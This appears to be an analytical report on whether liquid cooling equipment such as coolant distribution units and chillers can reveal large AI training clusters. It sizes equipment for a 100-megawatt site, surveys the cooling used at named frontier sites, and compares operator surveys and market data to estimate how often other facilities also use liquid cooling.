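CoolIT also sells the same CDU for "up to 74 enterprise racks", or about 27 kilowatts each. Racks of that power can run on air with coils in their rear doors, so the CDU isn't specific to accelerators. CDUs aren't new either. CoolIT Systems' *CHx2000* (2026), a company post about the unit's development, reports thousands in service since 2012. It also says that CoolIT designed the 2-megawatt model after cloud companies described their plans for large AI clusters, and that production began in October 2024. The post is marketing, but it gives a reason to treat large and small CDUs differently. A university or a bank could own a small one, while a buyer of many 2-megawatt units needs megawatts of dense racks to use them.

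The water temperature range in the data sheet for a coolant distribution unit (CDU) can help an analyst infer what other cooling equipment a site has. For a larger module, Trane (2026) specifies building water at 17–35°C and a flow of up to 3,600 liters a minute, so a site with that CDU has to keep its water at or below 35°C all year. Rittal (2026) allows 10–50°C, a range so wide that an analyst can infer almost nothing from it about the outdoor equipment.

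### A list for 100 megawatts

The designs are small next to a frontier training cluster, but their proportions allow a rough list for a site with 100 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.14 times the power of the AI servers, on the basis of expert advice and a GB200 reference design. The other 12% or so goes mostly to networking and storage. The two GB200 halls give ratios of 1.17 (Schneider Electric) and 1.11 (Vertiv), so 1.14 sits in the middle. The number of racks is then

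100,000 kW ÷ 1.14 ÷ 132 kW ≈ 665 racks

At 72 GPUs per dense rack, the site would hold about 47,800 GPUs. If coolant removes 87% of those racks' heat, it carries away 76 megawatts. Air in the halls must remove the other 11 megawatts from the racks and 12 megawatts from other equipment, or about 24 megawatts in total, allowing for rounding.

The number of CDUs depends heavily on how many spares the owner wants. At CoolIT's rating of 12 racks per unit, 665 racks need 56 CDUs, or 68 with one spare for every five. Schneider Electric installs three Motivair CDUs for every 16 dense racks so that two can carry the load if one fails, and at that rate the site needs 126. Vertiv installs two CDUs for every eight racks, and either CDU can carry the whole load alone, which raises the total to 168.

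The same proportions give an equipment list for an ordinary site with the same IT power, built to Schneider Electric's 2018 design. The table uses Vertiv's chiller size of 1,481 kilowatts throughout.

| Item | GB200 site | Ordinary site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 665 at 132 kW, plus networking and storage | 16,700 at 6 kW |
| Heat that coolant removes at the chip | 76 MW | None |
| Heat that room air removes | 24 MW | 100 MW |
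| CDUs | 68 to 168 | None |
| Indoor air units | 81 fan walls or 174 air handlers | 1,080 smaller air handlers |
| Buffer tanks | 770 m³ | 2,260 m³ |
| Chillers | 27 with dry coolers, or 116 without | 98 |

The last row matters most for recognizing an AI site by its chillers. Vertiv's design has no dry coolers, so its chillers remove all the heat. A GB200 site built this way would buy 116 chillers, compared with 98 for an ordinary site. Most of the difference comes from Vertiv's generous allowance of spares, two for every six working chillers, and very little from the chips. If the owner follows Schneider Electric and adds dry coolers for the coolant's heat, the chillers only have to remove the 24 megawatts in the room air. With Vertiv's allowances, that takes about 27 chillers, plus dry coolers for the other 76 megawatts.

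The number of chillers also means little without their size. Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2025) lists an air-cooled line of 704 to 2,992 kilowatts, and the largest water-cooled chiller in Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2026) provides 21 megawatts. Five of the water-cooled chillers would meet a 100-megawatt cooling load, not counting spares, and would probably stand indoors beside a row of cooling towers.

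CDUs allow a firmer conclusion about the type of racks, but the number of racks stays uncertain. If an analyst knows only that a site has ordered 100 CDUs, they could serve 400 GB200 racks on Vertiv's pattern, 533 on Schneider Electric's, or about 1,000 on CoolIT's rating with one spare in six, a range of 29,000 to 72,000 GPUs. Knowing the CDU model helps only somewhat. Vertiv's pattern provides 3.3 kilowatts of CDU capacity for each kilowatt of heat in the coolant, while filling CoolIT's units to their rating and adding the spares provides about 1.7, so even the total capacity ordered leaves the number of racks uncertain by a factor of two.

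The CDU order might not stand out. CoolIT advertises an output of 100 CHx2000 units a week, so it could make the minimum of 68 CDUs this site needs in less than five working days.

Newer racks change the list again. For "Rubin Next" clusters, Vertiv (2025) plans 16 racks at 269 kilowatts and 16 at 43 kilowatts in a 5-megawatt hall. At 100 megawatts, that is about 320 of the 269-kilowatt racks, fewer than half as many as with the GB200. If coolant removes all their heat, the CDUs must handle 86 megawatts instead of 76. The owner would buy more CDU capacity and less pipework to the racks for the same total power.

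### Warmer water and the dispute over chillers

Heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, so the temperature must drop at each step between the chip and the outdoor air. In Schneider Electric's GB200 hall, coolant enters the racks at 40°C and the building's water enters the CDUs at 37°C. With a 5 K gap between water and air, dry coolers can produce 37°C water on their own until the outdoor air reaches 32°C. With the same gap, an ordinary hall that needs 15°C water has to run its chillers' compressors, at least partly, whenever the air is warmer than about 10°C. In many places that is most of the year, so ordinary halls routinely buy chillers.

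NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks can take water at 45°C, but this is a smaller change than it appears because nVent's sheet already lists coolant entering GB200 racks at 45°C, cooled by building water at 41°C. With the same 5 K gap between water and outdoor air, a dry cooler could supply that 41°C water without evaporation or refrigeration until the air reached about 36°C. Each extra degree the racks tolerate reduces the hours per year when the site needs either one, possibly to zero in a cool climate.

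Sellers of servers and CDUs have concluded that data centers can do without chillers. NVIDIA limits the claim to a wide range of climates, but Supermicro claims without that limit, in its data sheet for a 1.8-megawatt CDU, that water at 40°C removes the need for mechanical chillers. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, agrees in *Integrated Design Principles* that warm water makes it possible to replace chillers with dry coolers and use much less water.

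Companies that design whole halls have mostly kept some chillers, and their figures show two reasons. The first is hot weather. Schneider Electric sizes its GB200 hall for outdoor air of up to 44°C, and at that temperature a dry cooler cannot cool water to 37°C, or even 41°C, without evaporating water or getting help from a chiller. Schneider Electric chose evaporation but offers an option with extra chillers for owners who want to use no water. The second reason is the heat that never enters the coolant. The same hall's fan walls blow air at 28°C, which requires water at 23°C, and dry coolers can supply that only when the outdoor air is below about 18°C.

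Chiller makers have answered the claim with products for the new racks. Trane's line card of May 2026 lists chillers, reference designs for NVIDIA's Rubin systems, and a "trim cooler", which uses outdoor air for most of the year and refrigerates only to take off the last few degrees on hot days. Trane sells chillers and Supermicro sells the racks that would make them unnecessary, so neither is neutral. Judging by the temperatures, an owner in a cool place can do without chillers for the coolant loop, while one in Dallas will want either evaporative cooling or some refrigeration in reserve.

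The second reason for chillers is weakening. GB200 racks release 13 to 20% of their heat into the room, while Vera Rubin racks release none. With Vera Rubin, the networking and storage racks become the main source of warm air, and they account for 14% of IT power in Vertiv's plan for Rubin Next. The hall still needs cold water for these racks if they stay air-cooled, but that need nearly disappears if their makers add cold plates.

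Owners benefit from switching to warm water, and this drives purchases. Schneider Electric says dry coolers use less energy than chillers and have a lower capital cost. Vertiv claims that warmer water makes its 142-kilowatt GB300 design up to 70% more energy-efficient over a year. Vertiv does not give a baseline alongside that figure, so the size of the gain is hard to judge, but a gain is consistent with the higher water temperature.

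A large bank of dry coolers beside a data center in a warm region suggests that the cooling water inside is warm, which in turn suggests cold plates. But a site without dry coolers may also use cold plates. In Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025), dry coolers cool three clusters of GB300 racks. Motivair, which makes the CDUs, describes a Schneider Electric design for three GB300 clusters that has high-temperature chillers instead. Two sites could therefore have the same accelerators and CDUs, and the one with chillers would look from outside much like any other air-conditioned building of its size.

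### Liquid cooling without new plant outdoors

Some owners add AI racks to an existing hall. Schneider Electric's mixed hall covers this case in three versions. All three have 80 ordinary racks at 12 kilowatts, six fan walls and three chillers that supply water at 20°C. They differ only in the AI racks and how those racks are cooled.

| Version | AI racks | New cooling equipment indoors |
|---|---|---|
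| Air-cooled | 24 at 40 kW | None beyond the fan walls |
| Liquid-cooled, heat to room air | 8 at 73 kW | CDUs that blow the heat into the hall |
| Liquid-cooled, heat to building water | 8 at 73 kW | Two CDUs on the existing water pipes |

The air-cooled version supports about a megawatt of AI servers with the same list of cooling parts as an ordinary hall, so cooling evidence of any kind would not distinguish the two. Carlini and Torell present it as the choice for operators who don't want liquid in their servers, though it takes up more floor space.

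The version that releases heat to room air uses a liquid-to-air CDU, which needs no building water. It has a coil and fans where other CDUs have a plate heat exchanger. In Schneider Electric's layout, these units stand across the hot aisle from the dense racks, and coolant leaves them at 40°C and returns at 50°C. The outdoor plant can stay unchanged only if the hall has spare cooling capacity. CoolIT sells a liquid-to-air CDU, the AHx240, for sites with no water available.

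Liquid-to-air CDUs don't scale well. Even with 240-kilowatt units, the largest that Supermicro lists, the 665-rack site would need about 320 before spares. The air handlers would also have to remove all 100 megawatts of heat instead of 24, which would take nearly 500 of Vertiv's 205-kilowatt units and defeat the purpose of piping liquid to the chips. Liquid-to-air CDUs therefore suggest a small cluster in an older building. An analyst who finds them can nearly rule out a large training site there, but not a small share of a training run spread over many sites.

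New halls raise the opposite problem, because the liquid equipment may be installed long before any dense rack. Schulz and Ye say that the infrastructure must be ready before demand arrives, and that refitting an air-cooled data center is extremely complex and costly. Their employer rents out halls with liquid cooling already installed, so they have a reason to stress the cost of refits. Schneider Electric, which sells the parts for refits, presents them as routine. Under either view, a careful landlord would install the pipes during construction, because that is cheaper than cutting into a working hall later.

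The industry calls such halls "liquid-ready". The term can mean only that the landlord has left space for CDUs and fitted valves on the building's water pipes, which adds little cost, or that the CDUs, their pumps and the pipework to every rack position are installed and tested. Vertiv describes its GB300 design as ready for liquid cooling and says it also supports air-cooled and hybrid layouts. In a hall like that, one room could hold 142-kilowatt racks and the next could hold web servers, even though the same cooling equipment was ordered for both.

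A CDU order from a company that buys its own servers is stronger evidence than one from a landlord, because the company has little reason to pay for CDUs years before it has racks to attach to them. Delivery dates also help, since CDUs that arrive in the same months as 132-kilowatt racks belong to a cluster that is about to run. If the CDUs have stood beside empty floor for a year, the site has no customer for them yet.

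## Which large AI clusters have used liquid cooling

A dense hall needs CDUs, but an owner can build a frontier cluster without a dense hall. Records of large AI sites give only patchy evidence of how often owners have done this. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build to track 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. It can usually work out who owns a site, when it started and roughly which chips it holds, but it seldom knows how those chips are cooled.

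Analysts have to rely on owners and their suppliers to learn which large AI clusters use liquid cooling, and few have been specific. Meta's engineers wrote in 2024 that they had no time to change the cooling of their buildings before installing H100s, so they kept using air. Supermicro, which built many of the servers in Colossus 1, showed racks with cold plates on the GPUs and a coolant distribution unit (CDU) in the base. Microsoft describes a closed liquid loop at its Fairwater sites. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus in Texas where OpenAI runs its Stargate cluster, describes one there too. Google has cooled most of its training TPUs with liquid since the third generation in 2018, but it doesn't publish what cooling each site uses.

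### The largest known clusters since 2022

The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit calculations per second. Sizes and start dates are mostly Epoch AI's estimates. "Inferred" means that the cooling was deduced from the type of chip or rack, without a statement about cooling at that site.

| Site and owner | Accelerator | Size (thousands) | Running since | Chip cooling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
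| GPT-4 cluster, Microsoft | A100 | About 25 (chips, reported) | 2022 | Air | Inferred |
| Two clusters, Meta | H100 | 25 each | Early 2024 | Air | Meta |
| Omaha, Google | TPU v5e to v7 | 199 | April 2024 | Probably liquid | Inferred |
| Colossus 1, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | H100, H200 and later chips | 280 | September 2024 | Liquid, at least in large part | Supermicro |
| Goodyear, Microsoft | Probably H100 at first | 210 | By January 2025 | Probably air at first | Inferred |
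| Pryor (North), Google | TPUs | 637 | By January 2025 | Probably liquid | Inferred |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | Trainium2 | 818 | June 2025 | Air | Epoch AI, Amazon |
| Horinger, Huawei | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81 | June 2025 | Unknown | None |
| Zhangbei, Alibaba | H20, by one account | 32 to 130 | By September 2025 | Unknown | None |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | GB200 and later racks | 1,019 | September 2025 | Liquid | Crusoe, rack type |
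| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | GB200 and GB300 racks | 769 | October 2025 | Liquid | Microsoft, rack type |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | GB200 and GB300 racks | 1,112 | October 2025 | Liquid | Inferred from rack type |
| Prometheus, Meta | NVIDIA GPUs, type unconfirmed | Under 637 | October 2025 | Unknown | None |

The size estimates are uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of any site at the time, and projected a million for October. Its later ranking leaves Prometheus out of the top five, and the fifth site has 637,000, so the estimate must have fallen. Epoch AI also cut its estimate of Omaha's size in May 2026 from 140,000 to 88,000 between two editions. These revisions affect how much each site should count, but not how it cools its chips.

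### NVIDIA's racks from GB200 onward

The three clusters with GB200 or GB300 racks are the easy cases, because such racks need cold plates whatever the owner chooses to publish.

Epoch AI's figures fit those chips. It counts a GB200 GPU as about 2.5 H100s. Each GPU in a 132-kilowatt rack accounts for 1.8 kilowatts, or 2.1 after multiplying by 1.14 to allow for networking and storage, which gives 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 all work out to about 1.2, while a site full of H100s would have 0.7. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI calculates computing capacity partly from the chips it believes a site has.

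NVIDIA sells its Blackwell generation of GPUs both in liquid-cooled NVL72 racks and in an air-cooled server, the DGX B200, which holds eight GPUs and draws about 14 kilowatts. An analyst who learns only that a site has Blackwell GPUs therefore can't conclude that it has coolant distribution units (CDUs). The analyst would also need a report that the site uses NVL72 racks, or a credible figure for rack power.

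### H100 clusters on air and on liquid

Cooling equipment was a less reliable sign of an AI cluster for the H100 than for any other chip generation, because H100 owners were split between air and liquid cooling. By July 2024, H100s supplied more than half of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

xAI chose liquid for Colossus 1. Epoch AI has the cluster at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, the month it started, and at 200,000 by February 2025. Pilz and colleagues think the larger total was 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the chip with more memory.

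Meta, by contrast, air-cooled the two clusters of 24,576 H100s each that it announced in March 2024. It used them in its work on Llama 3, one of the leading open models of that year. Its engineers had a deadline and their buildings were air-cooled, so they modified the servers to suit the buildings. Latif and colleagues' results suggest that Meta lost little training speed by staying with air.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft's H100 sites use liquid cooling. Its Goodyear campus in Arizona had about 58,000 H100-equivalents by January 2025 and 210,000 by September. Much of Microsoft's older fleet has no liquid supply to the racks, as the company said in 2023 when it introduced its Maia accelerator with a liquid-to-air unit beside each rack. Goodyear's first H100s were therefore more likely air-cooled, but the capacity added later could well be liquid-cooled.

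### Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends

Google's clusters would probably add to the liquid-cooled total if the company published more about how it cools them. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site holds four types of TPU, including the v5e, v6e and v7. Google sells the v5e and v6e as its economical models, and it links the v7 in groups of up to 9,216 liquid-cooled chips. It may not cool all four types the same way. The cooling towers outside don't show which method it uses, because they could serve either air handlers or CDUs.

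Less has been published about Huawei's clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power, Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and cooling towers at the operating buildings. How heat gets from the chips to the towers is unpublished. Huawei has offered both air-cooled and liquid-cooled Ascend servers, so the chip model is not enough to tell whether the campus uses liquid cooling.

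### A gigawatt of Trainium2 on outside air

The AI data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the strongest evidence that a frontier cluster does not need liquid cooling. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the site draws 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the most of any AI data center Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI writes that the site "forgoes external cooling infrastructure in favor of direct air-based cooling", but the same page lists the cooling type as unknown.

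In outside-air cooling, fans draw air into the hall, and it passes through the servers once before leaving the building. Amazon says that many of its facilities work this way and use no cooling water for most of the year. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* names the sites in St. Joseph County, where New Carlisle lies, as an example. One of the first buildings at New Carlisle draws about 57 megawatts, so if the air warms by 15 K, the building needs about 3,200 cubic meters of air per second.

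Amazon's Trainium2 racks in Indiana use little enough power that air can cool them. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. Epoch AI matches them to the first seven buildings, which draw 398 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per chip including everything else in the halls. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes the main Trainium2 system as having 32 chips in a rack. That makes about 25 kilowatts per rack, which is at the limit Rahkonen gives for ordinary air handlers and less than a fifth of HPE's figure for a GB200 rack.

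One source, Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale*, instead says the Trainium2 server has a liquid cooling system. But AWS vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman said in an interview, reported in Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*, that pretty much all of AWS's data centers used traditional air cooling and that this was fine for its chips at the time. *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also describes the buildings as designed for air cooling. Given these accounts and the calculation above, the trade article is probably the one that is wrong.

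New Carlisle is also a training site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe three AWS campuses, with over 1.3 gigawatts in total, as built solely for Anthropic's training, and they believed that Google served most of Anthropic's users at the time. They sell forecasts about these companies to investors and worked partly from satellite images, so "solely" may be too strong. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers experiments, training and serving.

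The same analysts describe Amazon's AI buildings as identical in design to its ordinary cloud data centers from five years earlier. At New Carlisle, then, an observer could not use CDUs or the building's form to tell half a million accelerators from web servers. The site's total power still distinguishes it, since few ordinary campuses come near a gigawatt.

### Whether air cooling will last at Amazon

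In an undated account of its cooling work, Amazon says that air alone is no longer practical or economical for tightly grouped AI chips. Its engineers went from a sketch to a prototype in four months and had the first production unit eleven months later. They also designed their own coolant distribution unit (CDU) because they judged that nothing on sale suited them. According to Futurum Group's *Can AWS’s New AI Infrastructure Offering Stand Out from Its Competitors?*, Amazon already runs liquid-cooled NVIDIA racks, so a single owner can use air and liquid cooling at once.

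Observers expected Trainium3 to complete the change to liquid cooling. Kalyanaraman had said that chips above 1,000 watts would need liquid, and Tom's Hardware took this as a strong hint about Trainium3. But Amazon designed two main racks for the chip, one with 32 chips and air cooling and one with 72 chips and liquid-cooled cold plates.

Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will add fourteen buildings by March 2028, with a combined 888 megawatts and about 930,000 H100-equivalents, all on Trainium3. Patel and colleagues say Trainium3 has twice Trainium2's 8-bit speed, so each chip counts as about 1.2 H100s, and the buildings would hold about 770,000 chips at 1.15 kilowatts each. By this rough estimate, a rack of 32 chips would draw about 37 kilowatts, which is within Rahkonen's range for air cooling, and a rack of 72 would draw about 83, well above it.

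In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into the air-cooled rack because it could be deployed faster. Few data centers were ready for liquid cooling, and a liquid-cooled rack in an air-cooled hall needs an inefficient liquid-to-air unit beside it. *Air cooling will dominate Trainium 3 rollout* (Lee and Hsiao, February 2026) reported a similar outlook, citing supply-chain sources who said Amazon had dropped an earlier plan to split the chips evenly between air and liquid cooling.

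The air-cooled version links 64 chips across two racks, while the liquid-cooled version links 144. Patel and colleagues think 64 is enough to run models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Above 4 trillion, they see a real benefit from the larger group, so the case for liquid cooling at Amazon gets stronger as models grow.

Trainium4 may also use liquid cooling. Amazon is designing it to work with NVIDIA's chip-to-chip links, in racks that can also hold GPU servers, and NVIDIA says this lets Amazon reuse the cooling system it already has for such racks. A rack shared with NVIDIA's newest GPUs would need a liquid supply. But Patel and colleagues describe a second version of Trainium4 with different links and warn that the NVIDIA version could be delayed. The first Trainium4 systems should begin operating in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's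 *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*.

Amazon is moving to liquid cooling sooner because it buys from NVIDIA. It already rents out Vera Rubin racks and plans to install another two million NVIDIA GPUs over two years (Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). But it will also start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). If some of them choose the air-cooled rack, large air-cooled clusters could appear in other companies' buildings too.

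In June 2026, Epoch AI noted that generators and cooling units were still under construction around Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle. The earlier buildings there have no outdoor cooling plant. The new units could supply liquid to cold plates, or they could chill air for Trainium3 racks that are too hot to cool with outside air alone.

The transition away from air cooling at this scale seems likely to be slow. Amazon says it is moving to liquid cooling, but its plan for Trainium3 shows how easily such a move can be delayed. Air-cooled chips installed in 2026 will probably still be running at the end of the decade, so an analyst who assumes that every new frontier cluster has CDUs will be wrong about Amazon for several more years.

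### Huawei's next chips

In September 2025, Huawei announced the liquid-cooled Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 of its upcoming Ascend 950 chips. At the same event it introduced the Atlas 850, an eight-chip server for customers whose halls have only air cooling.

Horinger is due to receive the new chips. Epoch AI expects its Building 6 to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950s by early 2028, after allowing for partly empty racks, and to draw about 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. A rack of four eight-chip servers would draw 57 kilowatts, slightly above Rahkonen's ceiling for air cooling, and a rack of two would draw 28 kilowatts, well below it. Huawei could therefore use either air or liquid cooling. The SuperPoD is the more natural choice for a large training cluster, because Huawei's chips are individually slower than NVIDIA's and the company makes up for that by linking more of them.

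### Older and export-limited chips

United States export rules limit the computing speed of chips that companies may sell to China without a license. In response, NVIDIA made the H20, which does about 15% as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100 and draws at most 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. An H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which 5.6 go to its eight GPUs. With H20s instead, it would draw about 7.8 kilowatts. A rack of three such servers would draw about 23 kilowatts and a rack of four about 31, which a good air-cooled data hall can handle.

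Older chips also make it easier to avoid liquid cooling. The A100 drew 400 watts in its most common form, and an owner who can't buy GB200 racks can still cool second-hand H100s with air by putting fewer in each rack.

Chips that can run without liquid cooling, such as the H20 and H100, use more electricity for the same computing power. Matching 100,000 H100s takes about 670,000 H20s. With networking and storage, the H20s would draw about 740 megawatts, compared with 145 for the H100s. Matching Colossus 2 would take over seven million H20s and about 8 gigawatts, more than half the combined IT power of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Matching it with H100s would take around 1.6 gigawatts, compared with Colossus 2's 0.95. Owners limited to such chips can therefore avoid liquid cooling, but they need much larger sites for the same computing power and still have to remove all the heat from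 the buildings. They also fall further behind the longer they rely on old chips, since the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei may be a large H20 cluster. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 213,000 H20s there in January 2026. Those chips would be equivalent to about 32,000 H100s, but Epoch AI's own series from mid-2026 lists 130,000 H100-equivalents at the site. Either the chips or the total must be wrong in one of the two versions, so Zhangbei shows little more than that a large H20 site is plausible.

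### Sensitivity by chip generation

The estimates below, of the share of frontier clusters that have rack-side liquid equipment, are rough and rest on the sites described above.

| Accelerator | Cooling on offer | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Mostly air | Under 20% |
| H100 and H200 | Air or liquid | 25–65% |
| GB200 and GB300 racks | Liquid only | Near 100% |
| Vera Rubin | Liquid only | Near 100% |
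| Google's training TPUs | Mostly liquid | 80–100% |
| Trainium2 | Air | Near 0% |
| Trainium3 | Air or liquid, mostly air in 2026 | Under 50% |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | Air or liquid | Too little evidence |

The range for the H100 is wide because the liquid-cooled share can be counted by cluster or by chip. Of four early H100 clusters (Meta's two, Colossus 1 and probably Goodyear), only Colossus 1 used liquid cooling, which is 25%. In early 2025 it held about 200,000 of the 307,000 chips, or 65%. The share of clusters is more useful to an analyst searching for sites, and the share of chips is more useful to one asking where most of the computing power is.

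Counting all chip types, the share of large AI clusters that use liquid cooling has risen. In early 2025, three of the six clusters in the table of sites that were still near the frontier used liquid cooling or probably did. By late 2026, four of the five largest sites did, all but New Carlisle, and those four held 81% of the five sites' computing power. A working figure of 80% for the largest American clusters seems fair, but it would drop to 60% if Google's Pryor site turned out to use air cooling. The sample is also tiny, and even if the five sites were a random draw, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 99%.

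Sensitivity should keep rising for the very largest sites. Epoch AI expects the record for largest site to pass during 2027 and early 2028 to a Google site, the developer QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, and Meta's Hyperion, none of which belongs to Amazon. A second tier of big clusters on Trainium3, Ascend or older GPUs could hold sensitivity down, and it may include the sites whose owners disclose the least.

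### What the record leaves out

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset of AI supercomputers covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. About three-quarters of the capacity they found is in the United States and 15% is in China. Their coverage of TPUs is limited because Google uses them in its own buildings and seldom announces where. Epoch AI's directory of 96 sites is newer and more detailed, but most of its sites are also in the United States.

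Gaps in the public data probably make estimates of how many clusters use liquid cooling too high. Suppliers like Supermicro have good reason to publicize liquid cooling, while an owner using fans and outside air has little to announce. Companies that publicize their clusters also have no reason to disguise them, but a state hiding a training run would. It could copy Amazon's approach with 25-kilowatt racks in a plain building, though it would use more power and train more slowly.

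No one needs cooling evidence to learn what Abilene or Colossus 2 is for, because the owners have told the press. An inspector would want it most for undeclared sites, many of which are presumably outside the United States. The two Chinese clusters in the table are the closest thing to a test of that use, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how either one cools its chips.

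## Who else buys liquid cooling

By the rough count above, about 80% of the largest American clusters use liquid cooling. Nobody publishes the false positive rate, the share of other facilities that use liquid cooling. Surveys of data center operators and estimates of equipment sales each provide some of the information needed to estimate it.

### What operators report

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, ran an online survey between April and June 2025 that asked which types of cooling organizations used in their data centers. Respondents could choose several. According to *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), 22% of the 512 who answered said their organizations used direct liquid cooling, and 75% said they used air handlers at the edge of the room. The institute counts both cold plates and immersion tanks as direct liquid cooling, so the 22% covers slightly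 more than direct-to-chip cooling.

Another question in the same survey gave a lower figure. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) reports that 18% of 388 respondents already used liquid cooling and 62% were considering it. In samples of this size, chance alone could move either adoption figure by about 4 points, so the two are compatible. GIXtools' *Liquid cooling becoming essential as AI servers proliferate*, a reposted article, also gives the institute's figure for early 2024 as 22%. If that is right, the share of operators using liquid cooling hardly changed as NVIDIA's GB200 racks began to reach data centers.

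Few of the respondents build frontier clusters. Of the survey's 1,033 participants, 3% worked for cloud or hosting companies and 29% worked for organizations that run their own data centers. The sample is useful here because most of these operators run the kind of site that an analyst wants to rule out, though it would be seriously flawed for estimating the whole market. A bigger problem is that, under the question's wording, a bank with ten data centers and one liquid-cooled rack counts as a user, so the share of sites with liquid cooling is probably lower than 22%.

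Uptime Institute surveyed 1,034 people for its *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* but offers the results only to subscribers. Its general survey that year asked 801 owners and operators about the power of racks at a single facility. In the institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 69% of facilities have typical racks below 10 kilowatts, and only 3% have typical racks of 50 kilowatts or more. In all, 13% have at least one rack that dense, up from 10% in 2025. Based on Rahkonen's 50-kilowatt limit for air cooling, roughly 13% of facilities probably need liquid cooling for at least one rack, and 3% need it for most of their racks.

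*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the average power of facilities' typical racks rose from 9 kilowatts to more than 11 in a year. Without a small number of new, very dense facilities, the average rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 kilowatts, so rack power in ordinary data centers barely changed.

AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, reports much higher figures. In its 2026 survey, 36% of respondents had deployed liquid cooling and another 28% planned to within 12 to 24 months, according to Upsite's *The State of Data Center Cooling in 2026*. Upsite has an interest because it sells cooling products, but the figures are AFCOM's. AFCOM's figure for average rack density rose from 16 kilowatts in 2025 to 27 in 2026, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026).

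AFCOM's average is more than twice the Uptime Institute's, and differences in method may explain part of the gap. The institute averages the most common rack density at each facility, which leaves out a few very dense racks in an ordinary hall. An average over all racks would include them. AFCOM's respondents may also run denser sites, in which case 36% is too high for data centers in general.

### What market researchers count

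Market researchers mostly measure the share of AI equipment that uses liquid cooling. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) put it at 14% of AI data centers in 2024 and forecast 33% for 2025. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026) put it at about 33% of AI chips for 2025 and forecast 53% for 2026 and nearly 60% for 2027. DIGITIMES's *Containerized data center and liquid cooling development* also forecasts that more than half of AI servers will use liquid cooling in 2026.

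These percentages leave out ordinary servers, so they can't be used to estimate how many cloud or bank data centers have CDUs. According to them, close to half of new AI chips are still air-cooled, a much higher share than in the largest clusters. Smaller AI sites and Amazon presumably account for much of the difference.

Manufacturers' revenue from liquid cooling was close to $3 billion in 2025 and will reach about $7 billion in 2029, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026). These figures include immersion tanks and rear-door coils. For direct liquid cooling alone, Dell'Oro put 2024 revenue at $1.1 billion, according to StorageNewsletter, and later estimated that sales were on pace to pass $2 billion a year, according to Converge Digest.

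The table compares these measures. The last row is calculated from Dell'Oro Group's (2026) August forecast that spending on all data center infrastructure will grow 22% a year to reach $120 billion in 2030, which implies about $44 billion in 2025.

| What is counted | Share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations using direct liquid cooling in any data center | 22% | 2025 | Uptime Institute |
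| Survey respondents who have deployed liquid cooling | 36% | 2026 | AFCOM, quoted by Upsite |
| Facilities with at least one rack of 50 kW or more | 13% | 2026 | Uptime Institute |
| Facilities whose typical rack is 50 kW or more | 3% | 2026 | Uptime Institute |
| AI chips with liquid cooling | 53% | 2026 (forecast) | TrendForce |
| Spending on all data center infrastructure | About 7% | 2025 | Calculated from Dell'Oro Group |

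ABI Research's *AI Compute and Regulatory Pressures Catalyze Fourfold Adoption of Liquid Cooling Technology* (2025) puts liquid cooling at 15% of spending on data center cooling hardware, or $970 million.

A small example shows how the shares can differ so much. Suppose 100 operators have 500 racks each, and 22 of them cool 8 racks with liquid. Then 22% of operators use liquid cooling, but only 176 of the 50,000 racks do, or about 0.4%. If one company with 10,000 racks, all liquid-cooled, is added, the share of operators rises only to 23%, while the share of racks rises to 17%. If every liquid-cooled rack needs the same equipment, the new company also accounts for 98% of the spending on it.

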